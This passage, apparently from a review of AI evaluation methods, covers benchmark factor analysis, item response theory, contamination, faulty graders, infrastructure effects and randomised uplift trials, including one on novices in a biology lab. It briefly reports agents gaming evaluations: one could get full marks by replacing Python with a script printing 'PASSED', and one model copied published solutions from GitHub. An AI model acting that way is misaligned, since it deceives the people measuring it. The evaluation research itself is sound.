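A likely reason is that trees are poorly suited to this problem with only 96 examples. A tree divides models into groups using thresholds, such as whether factor 1 is above 0.5, and makes one prediction per group. When the average score is the only input, a few divisions work fairly well. With three factors, the tree needs many divisions to approximate a weighted sum that ridge regression can calculate directly, and each group contains fewer models.

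The linear methods also had lower error, which is a good reason to prefer them here. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, and the conclusion depends on which one is used. The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in the hidden scores, while the plain average explained 77.1%. Zhu reports that these data don't determine the leading direction well, so an analyst who needs one number may do better with the average.

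### BenchMIRT

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, looks for several abilities in the answers to individual questions. The adaptive test by Hofmann and colleagues gave each model one ability per benchmark. BenchMIRT uses multidimensional item response theory, in which a question can depend on more than one ability. With two abilities, the usual form is:

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

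θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the question depends on each, and d reflects its difficulty. Suppose a question from a safety benchmark has a₁ = 0.1 for safety, a₂ = 1.5 for reasoning and d = 0. A very safe model that reasons poorly (θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = −1) would get it right 21% of the time. An unsafe model that reasons well (θ₁ = −1, θ₂ = 2) would get it right 95% of the time.

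Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without labels showing which kind of test each question came from. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which the researchers interpreted as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared when they repeated it from scratch. BBQ, one of the safety benchmarks, aligned much more strongly with general reasoning than with safety.

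The method can also detect when a single benchmark mixes questions that measure different things. In HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, most questions were related to safety, but requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics were much less so. WildJailbreak combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse. The harmful prompts were related to safety and the harmless ones to reasoning, so an average over both would be hard to interpret.

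A plain average score did slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their predicted performance on held-out questions. BenchMIRT is therefore more useful for examining questions than for ranking models.

The two dimensions also depend on which benchmarks Ai2 included. Six were reasoning tests and ten came from a safety suite, and Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix could produce different dimensions. Even HarmBench alone seems to need more than one dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared the correlations among HarmBench's questions with those in random data and rejected a single dimension, but could not identify what the extra dimensions represented.

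Explaining even HarmBench scores alone seems to require more than one factor. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compared the correlations among HarmBench questions with those in random data and rejected a single-factor explanation, but could not identify what the extra factors represented.

All of these studies borrow a method from human testing, where there are usually many test-takers who answer independently. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the data the standard methods were designed for. A hundred language models are a small sample for estimating the properties of 34,000 questions, and many of the models are closely related. The problem gets worse when researchers split the models by developer. The HarmBench study had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, too few to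 establish that its estimates for each developer were adequate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes the opposite approach to BenchMIRT and combines many benchmarks into a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method to track progress over periods in which individual benchmarks saturate. They modelled the score of model m on benchmark b as:

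score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. This is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of questions.

The formula lets us compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have α = 0.1. A third model scores 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. According to the formula, the third model is about 14 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 14 points below the hard one's. The new model is therefore about 28 points ahead of the old one.

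Such links matter because most of the scores are missing. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources that didn't always give every model the same tools and instructions.

Ho and colleagues' central assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. They say this is false and adopt it for simplicity. The prediction errors show where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted scores were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The developers may have concentrated on different skills.

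Ho and colleagues also compared the index with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA alone explained 75%, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. Six benchmarks did better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

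The 85% is weaker evidence than it appears, because both measures rise steeply over time, and any two such measures will correlate strongly even if they have nothing else in common. The same problem affects the correlation of 0.95 that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports, across 118 model versions, between the index and another capability measure based on different benchmarks. A stricter test would first remove the trend with release date, as Zhu did, and then check whether the same models score above the trend on both measures.

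Error estimation has improved since the original paper. Ho and colleagues drew error bars by changing one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse, which doesn't correspond to a stated probability. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses a Bayesian calculation that gives each model a 90% credible interval, a range that contains its capability with 90% probability if the assumptions hold. It also estimates noise separately for each benchmark. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to estimate capability from scores near the extremes. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the current version.

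Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither has an interval, though their scores aren't perfectly precise. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

The intervals are probably too narrow for specialised models, because the calculation treats a model's deviations from its expected scores as independent across benchmarks. A model trained mainly for coding will tend to do better than expected on every coding benchmark. If most of its results come from those benchmarks, its index will be too high, and more coding results will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

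The order of models in the index is easier to interpret than the size of the gaps between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not represent the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A straight line on a graph of the index might therefore curve under another reasonable formula. Epoch AI calls the index an early attempt at combining benchmarks.

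### Using these methods on a new test

Desai and colleagues' full analysis took about 1,050 hours on powerful graphics processors, but they have published the results for every model and item. A developer can now run a new test on some of the same models and compare it with the 56 benchmarks at much lower cost. The team that imagined a test of tenants' leases could proceed like this:

1. Write down in advance which tests should agree with the new one. Scores should follow reading comprehension and legal reasoning more closely than medical knowledge.
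2. Measure the new test's reliability, as noise would lower every correlation.
3. Calculate the relabelling statistic for the concepts most likely to interfere. If the test follows general knowledge more than legal reasoning, the questions may be answerable without reading the lease.
4. Include some tests with the same scoring format but a different subject. Strong agreement with these would suggest that the format is affecting the scores.
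5. Remove the trend with release date or model size, and repeat the comparison.
6. Predict the new test's scores from the other benchmarks, first with their average and then with several factors.

Zhu suggests that a test adds a new construct if it forms a separate factor and its scores are predicted better when several factors are used. A test that meets only the second condition shares some structure with the other benchmarks beyond their average. If a test meets neither condition, Zhu takes this as a sign that it only measures the general trend of progress.

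A test could fail both for other reasons. A test made of pure noise would fail because nothing can predict noise. An excellent test could also fail if no other benchmark covers the capability it measures, because a factor consists of what several tests have in common. Zhu recommends checking a test of this kind against an outside criterion, such as performance on real work.

Correlations also can't show that a group of tests measures the ability it is named after. Tests that share a flaw will form a clear factor and predict scores on new tests with the same flaw. Correlations can't distinguish one ability from two that developers have always improved together either, and reasoning and knowledge may be two such abilities. If training a model on new facts raised its knowledge scores but left its reasoning scores unchanged, that would be evidence that the tests measure different things, even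 if their correlation across all existing models were close to 1.

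## Experiments that change the test to see whether the score responds correctly

Evaluators can use experiments to answer questions that correlations can't, because they control what changes. A valid score should change when a model's capability changes, but not when something irrelevant does. Evaluators can check this by altering the test while keeping the model fixed, or by giving the same test to models they already know to be different.

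The cook with the offset kitchen scale could have found the 200 g error by reading the empty scale, without a certified weight or a second scale. Experiments that change an AI test likewise don't need a trusted benchmark, and they can find systematic errors that confidence intervals don't include.

The evaluator has to rule out chance before attributing a change in score to a change in the test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by agents at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. An agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so a 3-point change after rewording the prompt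 could easily be chance. If each version is run ten times, the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores falls to about 0.7, and a 3-point change would be a clear result.

### Fresh copies of a public test

A model that has memorised a public test should do worse on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of the school maths benchmark GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

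The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the team checked this. People who were shown four old problems and one new one, and rewarded for spotting the new one, succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, though they were so weak at maths that their scores had little room to drop. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops in score (a rank correlation of 0.6), which supports memorisation as part of the explanation.

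*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' scores on 89 coding tasks with their scores on versions that had altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. But altering a task can also make it harder, and without difficulty checks like GSM1k's, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from memorization.

The same paper has more direct evidence from four base models, which have only learned to continue text. After answering a test question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test in order, with their answers and a typo from the original. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models.

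That penalty is as harsh as possible, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. The published figures show that ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the GSM8K questions it had reproduced and about 86% of the others. It also solved all six of the HumanEval problems it hadn't reproduced. This suggests that the adjusted score is much too low, but ERNIE may also have trained on the remaining questions and failed to reproduce them word for word. A new version of each benchmark, with fresh questions, would give a better estimate of its ability.

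Researchers can also leak benchmark questions into training data on purpose to measure the effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a model trained on 15,000 clean examples with one trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The leak raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. The effect varied widely, with the score rising from 22% to 40% on the AIME 2025 maths competition but not changing on AMC 2023, another maths competition. If a model does equally well on a fresh copy of a benchmark, its old score is probably not inflated, but the old questions may still have leaked.

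### Correcting answers and graders

If a benchmark marks correct answers wrong, fixing it should raise the score of a model that hasn't changed. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tests this on a benchmark of workplace tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one, which changed about 14% of the tasks. Comparing a 2026 model's corrected score with GPT-4's original score would therefore overstate progress by eight points.

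When an experiment changes only the tests, reusing stored answers keeps differences between agent runs from affecting the result. Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, kept 5,688 attempts by coding agents at 237 tasks. When they changed only a task's tests, they ran the new tests on the stored solutions instead of having the agents try again. They excluded 35 tasks, including some they couldn't repair without changing the task's requirements.

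OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 often failed them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of all 500. The true share is probably higher, because an audit of failures will mostly miss tasks whose tests let wrong solutions pass.

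SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder coding benchmark, has tests that reject correct solutions and tests that accept wrong ones. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. In one task, agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". In another, the tests for a new data cache would accept a solution that never stored anything. To check a rewritten instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. They kept the new wording only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

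Corrections can introduce bias. Dan and colleagues found some of the faults by studying failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to notice faults that lowered those two models' scores than faults that lowered only other models' scores. Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the corrected benchmark. The repairs are probably correct because humans checked them, but it would be fairer to search for faults in the failures of every model in the comparison.

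Faulty tests can affect rankings as well as scores. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) recalculated the top 30 results on SWE-bench Verified, counting each failure on a flagged task as a success if it passed under relaxed tests. The third-placed entry moved to first, one that had tied for sixth moved to second, and the two that had tied for first fell to third and fourth. These are the largest changes that relaxing the tests could justify, since some of the extra passes may be wrong.

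### Changing the wording or the computer

Jo and Wilson assume that the shifts caused by phrasing average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. To test the effect of wording, an evaluator could therefore write several versions of each question, average the scores and use the variation between versions to estimate the error that can't be detected from a single wording. Evaluators could similarly give models the same questions in two formats to test the link that Desai and colleagues found between scoring format and correlations.

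An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic kept the Claude model, the tasks and the agent software the same, and tried six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest setting.

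Between the recommended resources and three times that amount, the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let agents install large software packages and run demanding tests. On one statistics task, some models first install standard data science tools, which uses up a small memory allowance before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

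Up to about three times the recommended resources, extra memory did not affect the score, but beyond that it made some tasks easier. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also advises treating leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards sceptically unless the setups are documented and match. The size of the effect varies by benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

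Internet access can affect scores far more. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are equivalent to about 16 percentage points on the benchmark.

### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can have an unfair advantage without having seen any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out that developers increasingly train models on material relevant to benchmark tasks. They don't regard this as malpractice, but it makes models hard to compare, much as exam results are hard to compare when only some students have practised on past papers.

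The train-before-test experiment gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark, which made the benchmarks' rankings agree more closely. To check whether the extra training had created this agreement artificially, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. For base models, the ranking on this measure before the extra training had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after it. The extra training therefore seems to reveal differences that already existed. For models that had also learned to follow instructions, the correlation was only 0.51, so the evidence is weaker.

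Equal preparation also makes a set of benchmarks seem to measure fewer separate abilities. The largest component of the scores explained 70% of their variation before the practice and 86% after it. Some of the apparently separate abilities in ordinary benchmark scores may therefore be differences in preparation.

The method also has a weakness: its results depend heavily on the choice of practice material, which should matter little. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained copies of the same small model, each on 1,000 examples from a different dataset. Their scores on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points.

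Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one example with a known answer, which teaches the model the format. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers. It tries each question several times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. Changing the starting example moved the score by less than 1 point. Because practising on the test questions could inflate the score, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

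They then applied the method to a maths model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions initially led the original by an average of 27 points, but the lead almost disappeared afterwards. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of it came from familiarity with the task. But practice on maths problems could also have taught the original model to reason better, in which case the lead was real and the original caught up. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead, so the procedure doesn't erase every difference. The 27-point lead, whatever its cause, also matters to someone who wants to use a model as it is.

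### Checking known groups

A score that never changed would pass every stability test, so the known-groups check tests whether the score separates models, or solutions, that other evidence has already shown to differ.

The simplest experiment compares an empty solution with a correct one. On all 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, an empty solution fails and the reference solution passes. The airline booking test that Caban describes fails this check, because idle agents passed many of its tasks. But the check can't detect whether an agent could tamper with the grading. Under SWE-Bench Pro's original grading system, an agent could get full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program on its computer with a script that printed "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now grade each solution on a fresh copy of the system.

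Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, allow a finer comparison because later ones should usually do better on a test of general ability. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a collection of tests in Finnish, uses a related check. It ranks several models at each checkpoint, calculates the Kendall correlation between consecutive rankings, and averages the results. The paper treats a value near 1 as proof that a task has predictive validity. That claim is too strong because a ranking can be stable but wrong if the task rewards a formatting quirk that one model has throughout its training. Checking whether each model's score rises with training would add useful evidence.

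The amount of training data can also define the groups. In the deliberate leak experiment, a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61%, compared with 42% for the one trained on 15,000. But the model with the leaked benchmarks, which had fewer than 14,000 examples in total, scored 44% on the Minerva Math test, compared with 37.5% for the 1.2-million-example model. That reversal would have been a warning sign even to someone who didn't know about the leak.

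Comparing models that differ greatly makes the check too easy. An early checkpoint and a finished model differ in knowledge, reasoning and fluency, so almost any test will give them different scores. Someone validating a reasoning test would learn more by comparing two copies of one model, only one of which had extra training in reasoning.

### Passing one experiment and failing the next

A memorisation probe can give a correct result and still be unable to detect a faulty grader, as happened with SWE-Bench Pro. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same kind of probe found much less memorisation. OpenAI later audited the new benchmark's tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew the recommendation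 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Testing a new method therefore takes several experiments, but many require little effort. The team with the imagined test of tenants' leases could submit blank answers, reword the questions, write some new leases, and re-mark stored answers after a lawyer had corrected the key, all without another legal benchmark.

Even a test that passed all these checks might not measure the intended capability. Suppose developers found that scores on BBQ, the bias benchmark that seems to track reasoning, barely changed with fresh questions, that rewording had no effect, and that the answer key was correct. BBQ could still be measuring reasoning rather than bias. To find out, they would have to make a model more biased without changing how well it reasons, and see whether its BBQ score got worse.

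## Checking evaluations against real work and randomised trials

All the evidence so far comes from tests. Even Zhu was predicting scores on hidden benchmarks. People who buy, regulate or forecast AI usually want to know what happens when somebody uses it for real work. One way to check an evaluation is to measure this directly.

### How a randomised trial measures the help AI gives

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) makes this comparison and a randomised one. Social scientists who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. Anthropic also recruited researchers who weren't yet using such agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two free months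 of its own agent, Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Some of the early adopters' advantage may therefore come from differences between the researchers themselves, although six months is a short time to turn a new project into a paper.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Any remaining difference comes from chance or from what Anthropic varied, which was the offer of free access rather than AI use itself. In the group with free access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group, and the gaps for analysis and robustness checks were 7 and 11 percentage points. When so few people change what they do, even a large benefit to each of them has little effect on the group's average.

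A trial also measures something different from a benchmark, which usually tests what a model can do alone. The trial compares a person who has the model with a similar person who doesn't. A developer might need 60 minutes to do a task by hand, or 25 minutes to prompt an AI, wait for its attempt and check it. If the attempt fails, the developer does the task by hand and has spent 85 minutes in total. With a model that succeeds 30% of the time, the average is 67 minutes, which is 12% longer than working without AI. A newcomer to the same project might need 180 minutes alone. If checking took the newcomer no longer, the same model, with the same benchmark score, would cut the average to 151 minutes, which is 16% less than working without AI.

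### METR's developer trial of 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it. Each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it, which reduced the effect of differences in skill between developers, just as testing two models on the same items reduces the effect of differences in item difficulty. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

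The developers' average time per task was an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it was not (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. Researchers therefore can't validate a benchmark against AI's effect on real work just by asking users how much time they saved.

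Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and knowledge about the code that nobody had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained and to need little background knowledge. The trial is too small to confirm any single explanation, and Becker and colleagues warned against assuming the slowdown would occur in other kinds of programming or with later models.

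### Why the trial became harder to run

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which had started in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI changed the time taken by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten returning developers and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones.

Both intervals include zero, but the evidence for a change from the first trial is stronger than the evidence for either result alone. Assuming the two trials are independent, the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 times its standard error on a logarithmic scale, which is more than chance would usually produce.

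METR nevertheless called the new data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, because the people and tasks were no longer a fair sample. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI saves 10% of the time on seven of a developer's tasks and 80% on three others of the same length, the average saving is 31%. If the developer leaves out those three, the measured saving will be 10%. This error is systematic, so including many more tasks in the second trial didn't remove it.

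Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made participation less attractive. Task times were harder to measure because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but it can't tell from the trial how much larger.

Time saved may also be a poor measure of benefit. In a survey from May, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value to a person, their team or its leaders. Someone who uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour may have saved a day of drawing by hand, but the gain in value is much smaller if only two of the charts were worth making.

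### Comparing two models on one fixed task

In February, METR had listed giving every participant the same task as one alternative. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot published on November 30. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

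This design avoids several of the problems in the second developer trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so people who depend on it have less reason to stay away. Participants can't hold back the tasks that AI does best, because they don't choose the task. Counting only active human time keeps a break during a long agent run from inflating the result.

The trade-off is that the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also comes from a single task, so it doesn't measure the speed-up of a whole laboratory, and adding participants wouldn't show how the result varies across tasks.

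A speed-up defined this way can also depend heavily on the cutoff time. If progress with the older model had nearly levelled off by hour five, its result would have improved only slightly by hour eight. The newer model might have reached the older model's hour-five result at about hour four, so a five-hour cutoff would give a speed-up of only 1.25. Plotting both groups' performance throughout the eight hours would give a fuller comparison than the single ratio.

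### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers and governments also use evaluations to judge whether AI could help a beginner make a biological weapon. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models helped people with very little laboratory experience.

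Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 people to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, with no teaching beyond safety and a short general course on using AI. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

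Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or making success 2.6 times as likely. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is not good evidence that AI made no difference.

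The trial was imprecise because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed success rate without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

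Measures of partial progress were more informative. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it carries less weight than one specified in advance.

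AI seems to help novices more when the tasks stay on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' share of correct answers from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The 3.4-fold increase is above the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task, so low precision alone probably doesn't explain why the laboratory effect was so much smaller.

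One possible reason is that hands-on skill is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Another is that novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although heavier users didn't do noticeably better in the cell task.

The models' mistakes also mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants first had to work out which pieces to combine, which needs no laboratory skill. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used a combination and method in their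 last attempt that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

The 41% doesn't show how everyone else would have done with better advice, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it weakens the view that hands-on skill was the only barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial's result may already underestimate the help a novice would get from them.

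### Professional work judged by people

Another way to get closer to real work is to give an AI agent whole jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, made up of real freelance projects such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

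The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. These percentages are consistent with a set of 240 projects, which would give a 95% interval of about 1% to 5% for the first score and 35% to 48% for the last, so sampling error can't explain the rise.

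Better models may not explain all of the rise in scores either, because the set-up changed. For Fable 5 and the models tested alongside it, the Center for AI Safety used stronger agent software and added a second agent to criticise each piece of work. This continued until the second agent approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. These changes make sense for finding out what a model can do, but they make the new scores harder to compare with the old ones.

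OpenAI's *GDPval* also covers professional work and appeared in the same month as the Remote Labor Index, but its results were much more favourable to AI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built its tasks for 44 occupations from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and concluded that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work. This can be consistent with the 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index because the tasks differ. Many Remote Labor Index projects require specialised software for 3D design, video or sound, which agents were bad at using. Both evaluations have a claim to be realistic, yet a reader who knew only one would have had a very different idea of what AI could do.

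Human judging is expensive, so evaluators want to automate it. According to the Center for AI Safety, GDPval's automated grader agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. An average agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's errors cancel out or all favour the same models.

On the Remote Labor Index, they did not cancel out. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, adjusted its threshold to match the human pass rate for four earlier models, and then applied the judge to two newer ones.

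| Model | Pass rate from human judges | Pass rate from automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge had been calibrated on weaker models and overestimated stronger ones by a factor of two to three. Shortened benchmarks had a similar problem when Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used weak models' results to predict strong models' results. The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though only a handful of models were compared. The Center for AI Safety explains the overestimates by saying that judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, while its 3D model was badly malformed. A judge that can't reliably open and inspect the 3D file will miss the defects.

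Models that rank highly can also fall short of an absolute standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Automatic tests against review of the whole work

For software, evaluators can compare automatic test results with human review of the same work. In March, METR (2026) asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written patches to their software that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They reviewed 296 AI patches, according to The Decoder. METR reports in its *Notes* that maintainers would reject roughly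 half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

LeadDev reports that maintainers approved only 68% of the known-good patches by human developers that METR had mixed in with the AI patches. To account for this strictness, METR divided the approval rate for AI patches by the rate for human ones. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

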